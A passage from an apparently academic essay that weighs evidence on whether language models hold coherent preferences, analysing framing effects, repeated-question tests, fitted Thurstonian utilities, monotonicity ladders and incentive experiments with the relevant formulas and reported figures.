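Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a chooser with random errors would behave identically. This chooser adds an error to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

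$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

The errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell curve. To prove the equivalence, we hold $\varepsilon_i$ fixed. A rival token $j$ loses to token $i$ if its error $\varepsilon_j$ is below $(u_i - u_j)/\tau + \varepsilon_i$, and the Gumbel distribution gives the probability of this. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals and averaging over $\varepsilon_i$ gives exactly the softmax formula.

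Economists have used this model since the 1970s to infer people's preferences from their choices. They have to estimate a person's scores because they can't observe them, but researchers can read the scores directly in an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download.

With only two options, what matters is the gap between their scores. If the preferred option leads by $d > 0$ and the errors have scale $s$, the agent picks it with probability

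$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-d/s)}$$

If an agent prefers one answer to another by 1.39 times the error scale, it gives the preferred answer 80% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 67%, and ten times the original noise lowers it to 53%. More noise moves the rate towards 50% but never below it, so an agent whose only flaw is random error may often give the answer it likes less, but in the long run it will not give that answer more often than the other.

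The equivalence does not show that a model has preferences, because it holds for anything that uses softmax, including a model completing a recipe. It also implies nothing about rewording, because the model computes its scores from the whole prompt and a new wording can change them. The coherent-agent account also requires that the gap $d$ between two outcomes be the same under every wording, and this could be false.

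### A bias for each wording

Suppose that each wording $w$ also adds a fixed push $b_w$ towards one of the options:

$$P_w = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(d+b_w)/s)}$$

If the push against the preferred option is larger than $d$, the agent now picks the other option more than half the time, although its preference has not changed. Huang's offset for yes-or-no questions is a term of this kind.

The difficulty is that some value of $b_w$ will fit any result at all. For any observed percentage and any supposed preference, one can solve for it:

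$$b_w = s\ln\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - d$$

In Wang and Zhang's voting game, the models chose B in 4.5% of trials under the first wording and 76.5% under the second, leaving out refusals and other unusable replies. (The figures of 4.3% and 68.8% given earlier count those replies as not choosing B.) If we treat the 82 models as a single voter, the preference we infer depends on how we assume the wordings are biased. If the first wording is unbiased, the voter prefers A and would choose it 95% of the time. If the second is unbiased, the voter prefers B and would choose it 77% of the time. If the two wordings push equally hard in opposite directions, the voter prefers A and would choose it 72% of the time. The data determine the difference between the two biases, which is 4.2 times the error scale, but not which option the voter prefers.

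To be testable, a bias therefore has to predict answers other than those used to estimate it.

### Asking the same question twice

Psychologists can check whether random error is enough to explain inconsistent answers. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, asked people the same question twice within a block of trials, with many other questions in between. They assumed that a person's true preference stays the same within a block, so any disagreement between the two answers must come from error. If the error rate is $e$, the answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. A researcher who sees 32% disagreement can therefore estimate an error rate of 20%.

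Now ask the question once in each of two wordings. If the preference is the same under both and the error rate is still 20%, the answers again disagree 32% of the time. If the preference itself flips, they disagree whenever both answers are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

| Hypothesis | First wording twice | Second wording twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference, 20% error | 32% | 32% | 32% |
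| One preference, 40% error under the second wording | 32% | 48% | 44% |
| One preference, and a bias that overturns it under the second wording | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| A different preference under each wording | 32% | 32% | 68% |

The second row matters because one wording may simply be harder to follow. As long as both error rates are below one half, two answers to the same question disagree with probability

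$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

which is always less than one half. More than 50% disagreement between wordings, in a large enough sample, therefore rules out one preference with random error, even if the amount of error varies. But the last two rows are identical. The test can show that random error is insufficient, and it cannot distinguish a biased measurement from a changed preference.

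Two invented participants in Birnbaum and Bahra's paper show how overall rates can be misleading. Each answers two questions in each of 20 blocks, and each question offers two gambles, one of which is better by any reasonable standard. Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40. Her two answers disagree in 9 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 34%. Someone who always preferred the better gamble but made errors at that rate would pick the worse one twice in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks. Jane does so in 2, so error explains her choices. Joe picks the worse gamble only 12 times, but his answers disagree in just 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of 11%. He picks the worse gamble twice in 4 blocks, while error alone would produce about 0.25 such blocks, so he did prefer the worse gamble some of the time.

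The test also gives clear results with real people. Of 102 students, 67 picked the worse gamble in both questions of a block more often than they picked the better gamble in both.

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, imagines someone who chooses between A and B twice in each of 20 blocks, picking A both times in the first 8 blocks and B both times in the other 12. Overall this person picks B 60% of the time, which looks like a mild preference with a lot of noise. If the answers were independent, the two answers within a block would disagree 48% of the time, but they never do, and the person's choice changes only between blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra have found real participants who came close to this, reversing their choices on all 20 problems from one block to another. The same pattern with prompts in place of blocks would most favor shard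 theory's contextual-values account.

Language models are in one way easier to test than students, because a model has no memory of a question once a new session begins. With students, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other trials between any two appearances of the same question in one of their studies. However, a model at low temperature gives nearly the same answer every time to identical text, so its apparent error rate is close to zero, and even a trivial paraphrase that changes the answer will look like a systematic effect. It is fairer to repeat the question with a change that should not matter, such as which option comes first. Birnbaum's repeated questions did this too, since the person might have to press a different button to give the same answer.

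### What the voting game rules out

Wang and Zhang asked each model 20 times under each wording, so their results allow this test, which the random-error explanation clearly fails. The 14 Claude models chose A in all 210 usable replies to the first wording and B in all 200 usable replies to the second. The seven Llama models chose B in 0 of 140 replies to the first wording and 119 of 140 replies to the second.

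A mixture of noisy models with different preferences cannot explain these totals if each model picks its favourite at least half the time, however confusing the wording. B got 4.5% of the votes under the first wording, so at most 9% of the models can prefer it. Even if those models always chose B under the second wording and the rest chose it half the time, B would get 54.5% of the votes, less than the 76.5% it received.

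DeepSeek is the exception. Its three models chose B in 15 of 60 trials under the first wording and 21 of 60 under the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. One preference plus random error is still enough to explain these models' choices.

For the other ten families, Wang and Zhang report very small p-values for the difference. These overstate the evidence because the 20 repetitions are far from independent. At a temperature of 0.1, most models would tend to repeat their answers, so the number of separate observations per wording is closer to 82 than to 1,640.

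The low temperature also makes the reversals look stronger than they may be. A score gap of 0.5 gives the preferred option 62% of the choices at temperature 1, but over 99% at temperature 0.1. A unanimous vote for A followed by a unanimous vote for B could come from a model that leans slightly one way and then slightly the other. A fairly small bias, or a small change in how much weight the model gives to the group, would be enough to cause this.

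The first wording states that anyone who chooses A will survive. The second only implies this, but states that everyone will survive if B wins a majority. If models rely too much on what the text states and too little on what it implies, reasoning before answering should reduce the effect of the wording. In an exploratory comparison, models chose B in 81% of all replies to the second wording without visible reasoning and 25% with it. For the first wording, the figures were 5% and 0.3%.

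The models that reasoned favoured A under both wordings. Random error could explain this if the second wording was much harder to follow than the first. But the two groups drew on different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference. The comparison still fits a failure of inference better than two settled sets of values, since settled values should survive some reflection. A defender of contextual values could reply that reasoning is another context, in which more cautious values take over.

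The reversal therefore counts against only one version of the coherent-agent account, the one in which wording adds nothing but random error. The other explanations given earlier for this game remain possible.

### Position and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster studied a more mundane decision in much more detail. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, giving each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster read the models' scores for each letter directly for the seven open-weight models, and mostly sampled repeated answers from the five private ones.

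In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio, so the gap between their scores should be zero and random error would split the choices evenly. Buchanan and Foster's index is 1 for an even split and falls to 0 when a model always picks the same letter. Nine of the twelve models had an index below 0.1, which means they favoured one letter by odds of more than 19 to one. Random error alone again fails to explain the choices, but this result is compatible with coherent values. An indifferent agent still has to pick an option, and if it habitually picks the first letter, it gets the same portfolio.

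Option position is a problem only if it affects choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster showed the model every pair in both orders. If the model's content-based preference for one portfolio is $d$ and its bias towards the letter A is $b$, the gap in favour of A is $b+d$ in one order and $b-d$ in the other. The model picks the same letter both times only if the bias is larger than the preference. So if the model has a stable preference and a modest bias, position should decide only close choices.

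In the open-weight models, position decided none of the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 14% of the pairs in which a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of the pairs that the researchers had matched to be about equally attractive. The noisy-agent explanation predicted this pattern, and the prediction could have failed. The result does not count much against contextual values, since a model with several values also has to settle near-ties somehow. But it shows that a large change in answers can come from something unrelated to what the model values.

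However, the bias varies. On the menus that Buchanan and Foster designed for their main estimates, Qwen 3 8B leaned towards the first letter. On a random sample of similar menus, it leaned towards the second, by a larger amount. When the researchers told four models to explain themselves before answering, the bias grew in all four and also changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. These were small models following an instruction, so the result need not conflict with the smaller framing effects in reasoning models. But if the bias term has to vary from menu to menu, it comes closer to a free adjustment that can fit any result.

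Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. If a model chooses by giving each portfolio a fixed score plus random error, the addition should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, which is a probabilistic version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the odds did change. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.92 on this test, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%. The worst, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.12, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change.

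Buchanan and Foster think these violations have the same source as the position bias, because the models with the strongest bias include those with the largest violations. But across all twelve models the correlation is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B treated identical portfolios almost evenly and still scored 0.33 on the test with a third portfolio, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a strong position bias and a low score on that test. Something other than position must be involved. The model might infer the normal range of returns from a bad option, which would be context as information, or the option might just disturb the computation. The models' preferences changed in strength but mostly kept their order, so this result is little evidence that a different value had taken over.

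The evidence most favourable to contextual values is in a robustness check. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with a utility function that rewards expected return μ and penalises risk:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where σ is the standard deviation and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. They then repeated the exercise with the same portfolios in two other wordings, one of them a compact table. Consider a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%. According to the fitted figures, with the position bias removed, Gemma 4 31B picks the riskier portfolio between 90% and 95% of the time under all three wordings. Ministral 3 8B picks it 40% of the time under the original wording and 56% under either of the others.

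A bias towards a letter cannot explain Ministral's change, because the estimates exclude it. The wording seems to have changed how the model trades off risk against return. Within each wording, at least 89% of Ministral's choices among sets of three portfolios formed a consistent ranking. This roughly matches the pattern that would distinguish the accounts, in which each wording produces its own ranking. It is a weak example, though, because both percentages are close to 50% and moving numbers into a table may only change how well a small model processes them. For Gemma 4, a single attitude to risk explains the answers under all three wordings about equally well.

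### How much of the variation comes from phrasing

With many questions and many wordings, it helps to have a single measure of how much the phrasing matters. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid I]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid p] \mid I)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)]$$

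Here $v$ is the answer, $I$ is what the user wants to know, and $p$ is the exact wording. The first term is the variation due to meaning. The second is the variation due to phrasing when the meaning stays the same. The third is the variation that remains when the prompt is identical, which corresponds to random error.

This is closely related to asking the same question twice. If a model picks an option with probability $P_1$ under one wording and $P_2$ under another, the rate at which answers disagree between wordings minus the average rate at which they disagree within one wording is always $(P_1-P_2)^2$. The variance due to phrasing is a quarter of that. In the earlier example, 0.68 minus 0.32 is 0.36, so phrasing contributes 0.09 to a total variance of 0.25, or 36%. If we again treat all the models in Wang and Zhang's game as one voter, phrasing contributes about 54% of the variance.

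Kunievsky and Evans applied their method to 15 practical questions, such as how many trucks someone needs to move a given number of boxes. They made 50 versions of each question by having a model translate it through two other languages and back into English. They also varied one number or detail that should change the answer. They collected 50 answers from each model for every combination of version and value, or 7,500 per question.

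Phrasing accounted for less than 10% of the variance in 65 of the 75 combinations of model and question. Random variation usually accounted for much more. The highest share for phrasing was 38%, for Gemma 3 27B on the length of a journey to Sydney. These figures are not directly comparable with the 54% from the voting game, because Kunievsky and Evans used a temperature of 1, which increases random variation and so reduces phrasing's share of the total. Their questions are also about estimating quantities, and a shard theorist has no particular reason to expect different wordings of such questions to activate different values.

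The truck question shows why a low share for phrasing is poor evidence of coherence. For Llama 3.1 8B, phrasing accounted for 5% of the variance, but the number of boxes accounted for only 2%, so the model was close to ignoring the number. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of boxes accounted for 81% and phrasing for 2%. A model that gives much the same spread of answers to everything will look robust to rewording, but to show a stable preference, its answers also have to change when the outcomes do.

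The method makes an awkward assumption when applied to values. Kunievsky and Evans treat any effect of phrasing as a failure to separate what the user wants from how the user happens to write. But they also point out that small changes of style in human text often go with differences in the writer's personality, mood or habits, so a model that responds to style may have learned something true about writers. The second term in the formula would then include some informative context along with bias and pattern matching, which the formula cannot separate.

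### Variation that comes from the scoring

Rigid scoring can make a model look far more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In one striking case from *Flaw or Artifact?*, Gemma 2 9B answered the same multiple-choice science questions under 12 different prompt templates. When the scoring software compared the probabilities of the answer letters, the model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model read the answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

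The software had treated the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. The same problem can affect forced choices about values. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were neither A nor B. A researcher who compares only the two letters learns which one has the higher probability, and has to assume that the model would choose the same option in its own words.

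Scoring does not explain all of the variation, though. Human graders checked answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. These questions have correct answers, which help a judge recognise the same answer in different words, but a moral dilemma or a question of political opinion may have no answer key. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares the two types of question for this reason, and notes that earlier studies found answers about values to depend on option order, labels, forced-choice formats and paraphrase.

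Random error can't explain the difference between the two wordings in the voting game, however the unusable replies are scored. If every unusable reply to the first wording had been a vote for B, and every one to the second a vote for A, B would still have won only 10% of the vote under the first wording and 69% under the second.

### Reframing compared with ordinary paraphrase

The most helpful comparison would be between a change of wording that might plausibly activate a value and one that should not. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Framing Matters*. They collected about 24,000 scenarios involving moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations, each with two possible decisions. They rewrote the scenarios to emphasise particular values while trying to preserve the facts. For example, a post "with harmful ideology" could become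 a post that is unsafe for people, or a contested idea that raises an open debate. For comparison, they also made ordinary paraphrases with no such emphasis.

The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered several times, and the researchers took the majority answer, which removes much of the random error. Ordinary paraphrase changed this answer in 18% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and the value-laden versions changed it in 36% to 47%. Emphasising short-term or long-term consequences also had more effect than paraphrase. More vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrase, and slightly less in two of the models.

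The paraphrase figures can serve as an estimate of error, if one assumes that a value-laden rewrite brings the same incidental disturbance as a plain one. Let $W$ be the rate of change under paraphrase, $B$ the rate under the value-laden version, and $q$ the share of scenarios in which the underlying answer really flips. Then

$$B = (1-q)W + q(1-W), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{B-W}{1-2W}$$

This gives about 26% of scenarios for Mistral 7B, 34% for Llama 3.1 8B and 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In that share of scenarios, emphasizing values had an effect that ordinary rewording does not have. Error unrelated to content, whether from sampling or accidents of phrasing, cannot produce that difference.

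The contextual-values account predicts this pattern fairly naturally, since words about safety would activate a concern for safety and words about open debate a concern for free expression. But Hwang and colleagues wrote each value-laden version to favour the option that the model had originally rejected, so the experiment tested for reversals in the direction where they were easiest to find. The rewording probably also changed the facts. Calling a post harmful makes a claim about it that calling it contested does not, so a reader with perfectly stable values could reasonably treat the two posts differently.

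The medical triage results raise the same doubt. Describing one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant changed Llama's answer in 79% of triage cases, compared with 42% for paraphrasing. In the moral dilemmas, it changed the answer in 12% of cases, slightly less than paraphrasing. Urgency is a legitimate reason to treat one patient before another, so an agent with one set of values should respond to it most in triage. Pattern matching could produce the same result, because text about emergencies usually continues with someone acting at once.

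A defender of noisy elicitation could still call these effects a bias, but it would have to favour protective options when the text mentions danger and permissive ones when the text mentions debate. Unlike a bias towards answering "A", it would depend on what the sentence means and which outcome serves the concern it raises. We would expect almost the same choices from such a bias as from a contextual value, at least within a single question.

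## Fitting one utility function to forced choices, and testing its reach

Asking a model thousands of questions about the same outcomes can show whether its answers are consistent with one another, whereas a single answer cannot distinguish a bias from a value. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models this way and found that a single utility function predicted most of each larger model's choices. This is the strongest behavioural evidence for the coherent-agent account. Later studies tested whether such a function still predicts a model's choices when the outcomes change slightly, or when the model is doing something other than answering a survey.

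### One ranking of 500 outcomes

The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked most questions ten times, at a temperature of 1, and presented each pair in both orders. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in the ranking or had appeared in few comparisons.

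They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of picking outcome 1 over outcome 2 depends on how large the gap between their means is compared with their combined spread $s$:

$$P_{12} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

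Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is a version of the random-error model in which every outcome has its own amount of error.

The fit could easily have failed, because two numbers for each outcome make about 1,000 in total, far too few to reproduce arbitrary answers about 124,750 pairs. If a model had answered at random, the fitted utilities would have predicted only half of its choices on held-out pairs. Instead, accuracy on these pairs rose steadily with the scale of the model. Random answers would also produce a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak, in 25% of triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

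Larger models also came closer to the rules of expected utility. Their utility for a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched an average of its utilities for the individual candidates winning. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

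A crude bias towards a letter or a word cannot explain these results. The pattern-matching account is more plausible, because the utilities of larger models were also more alike across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models were trained on much the same text. They argue that the utilities nonetheless have far more structure than an ordinary bias. But people with fairly orderly preferences wrote much of that text, so a model could have picked up the structure along with the associations.

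### Why a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks

The method treats any inconsistency left after fitting as noise, and a model can score well on its measures despite quite a lot of it. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes in the order a, b, c. Its answers form a cycle only if it gets the widest comparison (a against c) wrong and both narrow ones right, or the widest right and both narrow ones wrong. If it always gets the widest comparison right and independently gets each narrow one wrong 10% of the time, cycles appear in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of triples. A model can therefore contradict its own ranking on one in ten close comparisons and still look almost perfectly transitive.

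Mazeika and colleagues also remove one kind of inconsistency, position bias, before fitting the utility function, so the fit measures only the consistency of the adjusted data. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference, so they average the two orders and record an even split. Averaging made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, and Buchanan and Foster's finding that position mostly decides close choices supports this interpretation.

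A larger problem is that a contextual-values account also predicts a good fit. All the questions in the main experiment came from one template. If that template activates one set of values, the answers will form one ranking, however the model would behave in other contexts. The answers could form one ranking even if each outcome activated different shards. Suppose a mention of money activates one shard and a mention of poverty activates another, and each makes a bid of fixed strength. Every outcome then has a fixed score, so the outcomes can always be ranked. The shards would disrupt this ranking only if the strength of their bids depended on the other option or on the surrounding task.

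Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on the template. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue, and replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the rankings do not come from one particular wording, but the checks varied only the form of the question, not the task.

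Another check came closer to changing the task. The prompt showed the model part of a code base, a description of a fault and a patch to repair it, then posed the usual forced choice. The model's utilities barely changed. But the repair was already finished and the outcomes had nothing to do with the code, so the model was still answering the same survey question, just after a long unrelated passage.

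A strong correlation also permits a fair number of reversals. If two sets of utilities are normally distributed and have correlation $r$, the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, this is about 10% of pairs.

Assigning the model a persona had a much larger effect. To map political opinions, Mazeika and colleagues began the question with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation for Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.13 means opposite orders on about 46% of pairs, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings. The persona account predicts this result directly. The result is weaker evidence against the coherent-agent account, since a coherent agent could follow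 an instruction to imitate someone. But it shows that a forced choice measures the preferences of whichever character is answering.

### Testing the ranking on better and worse versions

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes should also help predict preferences over close variants of those outcomes. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this principle with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome by varying a single property. Their instructions gave the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after an audit by GPT-5.5.

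Each model then chose between each step of each ladder and each of the same 30 comparison outcomes, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. The seven win rates for one ladder against one comparison outcome form a curve, so each model has 3,000 curves. A coherent chooser's curve should never fall as the steps improve. The table gives the share of curves that never fell, and the share with a statistically significant upward trend, for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

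| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

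Ajayi and colleagues argue that a coherent model would score close to 100%, and that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are. But a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, so interpreting the score requires knowing how often a coherent but noisy chooser would also fail.

If trials were independent and two neighbouring steps each had a true win rate of 50%, the better one would do worse over 20 trials about 44% of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which a model mostly repeats itself, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. The remaining error comes from the particular text, such as an unfortunate word in one of the steps, so repeating the question does not average it out.

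Suppose that a model has a stable ranking, and that each step has an independent probability $e$ of ending up on the wrong side of the comparison outcome. If the comparison outcome is better than the whole ladder, the model should reject all seven steps. It will pass the test if it makes no errors, or if its errors happen to affect only the top steps, so the probability of passing is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} e^k(1-e)^{7-k}$$

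At an error rate of 10%, this figure is 54%, or about 60% if the comparison outcome belongs in the middle of the ladder. GPT-5.4's 58.6% with reasoning is therefore roughly what we would expect from a coherent chooser that makes one error in ten. To match GPT-5.4's 41.3% without reasoning, a coherent chooser would need an error rate of 14% to 17%.

The paper's measures of trend suggest that most failures are local. One measure finds the closest curve that never changes direction and calculates how much of the variation it explains. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the average was 0.88. Curves that never fall score 1, so the rest must average about 0.80. A significant upward trend appeared in 77.2% of this model's curves, but only 41.3% never fell, so at least 36% rose overall despite dipping at some point. Both measures are somewhat generous, because the first also gives high scores to curves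 that steadily fall, and the trend test counts near-identical repetitions as separate evidence. Even so, the model usually seems to respond to improvements in the right direction, with frequent small mistakes.

This defence works less well for the kind of noise in the Thurstonian model. When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 without reasoning to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time. Only 6 of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours, so even if all the mistakes involved neighbours, it would still have picked the better neighbour about 96.5% of the time. If the steps were evenly spaced and every outcome carried the same amount of error, steps this far apart would produce dips in only about 4% of curves, but 59% of GPT-5.4's curves had them.

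Anyone who keeps a single ranking therefore has to say that the error depends on the pair. This is plausible, because a model choosing between a poor generator and an excellent one only has to recognise which is better, while a model choosing between a generator and a change in tax policy has to weigh two unlike things, which people also find harder. But an error that depends on what is being compared is close to a weight that depends on context, and the contextual-values account could explain the same dips by saying that each pairing brings up different considerations.

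The steps may also differ in more than the intended property. If a stronger version of a policy also sounds more coercive, a chooser with stable values might like it less. GPT-5.5 checked neighbouring steps for such differences in one part of the audit, and only 9 of the 146 original ladders passed, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive on this point.

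Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the failures, because it would have spread them evenly across subjects. When the models answered without reasoning, an average of 38% of their curves for outcomes about personal freedom never fell, compared with 68% for those about life and species. But random error changes choices most often when outcomes are close in value, so even a coherent chooser would fail more often on some subjects than on others. The samples are also tiny, with three ladders about personal freedom and four about life and species.

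### The effect of reasoning on consistency

Reasoning helped most clearly in the three GPT-5.4 models, where it raised the share of curves that never fell by 17 to 33 percentage points. The share rose by only 4 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 in Nemotron, and it dropped by 9 points in GLM-4.5.

Part of it may come from flat curves. If a model prefers a cure for a disease to every version of a generator, the generator's win rate is zero at all seven steps, and the curve passes even though the generator's quality made no difference. With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves never fell but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a rising trend in all six models, which suggests it made more contests one-sided. A coherent agent may well have many one-sided preferences, but such contests provide little evidence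 of how finely it ranks outcomes.

There was probably some real improvement too. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices from each step's position in the ladder and the identity of the comparison outcome. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reasoning raised the score from 0.85 to 0.94 for GPT-5.4 Nano, and by 0.02 to 0.03 for the two larger models. They think reasoning gives a model better access to an evaluation it already has, because the gains were smallest on the subjects where the model had been least consistent. This would fit a model that has a stable ranking but gives noisy answers, if reasoning reduces the noise.

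Mazeika and colleagues' trend with scale did not reappear. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 60.0% of the curves did not fall, slightly more than for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. But these results do not support the idea that models come closer to a single utility function as they become more capable.

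### Offering a model what it prefers

People's preferences usually affect what they do as well as how they answer surveys. Someone who cares about pandas, for example, will tend to work harder when the work helps pandas. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences also affect what they do. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four areas: lives saved (compared by religion, by animal species and by country) and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

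The models then entered imaginary writing competitions. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the same research, gives a typical prompt. The model has to write an essay on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and is told that if the essay wins, a sponsor will fund a conservation project that will save 60 giant pandas. Other tasks were abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model did each task once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing which outcome each was written for.

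Across 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). It did not win reliably more than half the time in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The models could write better when the prompt asked them to. Zhou and Ackerman kept the competition, offered the same good cause in both versions and added a plea for maximum effort to one of them. Texts written with the plea won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, such as research on bioweapons targeting particular ethnic groups, the models that did not refuse wrote worse. Their texts won 40.5% of the time against texts from a competition with no stated outcome.

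Does a coherent agent have to try harder for an outcome it prefers? It should make an extra effort if

$$\Delta p\,[U(\text{outcome}) - U(\text{nothing})] > c$$

where Δp is how much the effort raises the chance of winning and $c$ is what the effort costs the agent. If $c$ is very small, saving cockroaches might be reason enough, and the agent would then work equally hard for cockroaches and pandas. But it should work harder for either of them than for nothing. Zhou and Ackerman compared their prompts with a competition that had no stated outcome, and found that the quality of the writing did not increase with the utility of the outcome. Even the chance to save 1,000 human lives brought no improvement. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference.

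The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their reasoning. The first point is not decisive, because a mention of bioweapons could disrupt a model's writing whether or not it believed the story. The prompt also included an instruction to focus solely on the essay topic, which a cooperative writer could take as a request to ignore the prize.

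The fitted utilities are harder to reconcile with the finding that only bad outcomes had an effect in these experiments. A utility function has no natural zero, so a step from neutral to good should matter in the same way as a step from neutral to bad. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a similar pattern among the widest utility gaps, where the only significant result came from policies. The models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, but not better for those they ranked high. However, the bioweapons and other harmful causes did not come from the fitted rankings, and they may be much further from neutral than anything on the good side.

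### Where fitted preferences do predict behaviour

Preferences measured through forced choices can predict behaviour on another task when that task also asks for a judgment. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. The models' choices between pairs agreed closely with the rankings they gave when asked to rank a whole list (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

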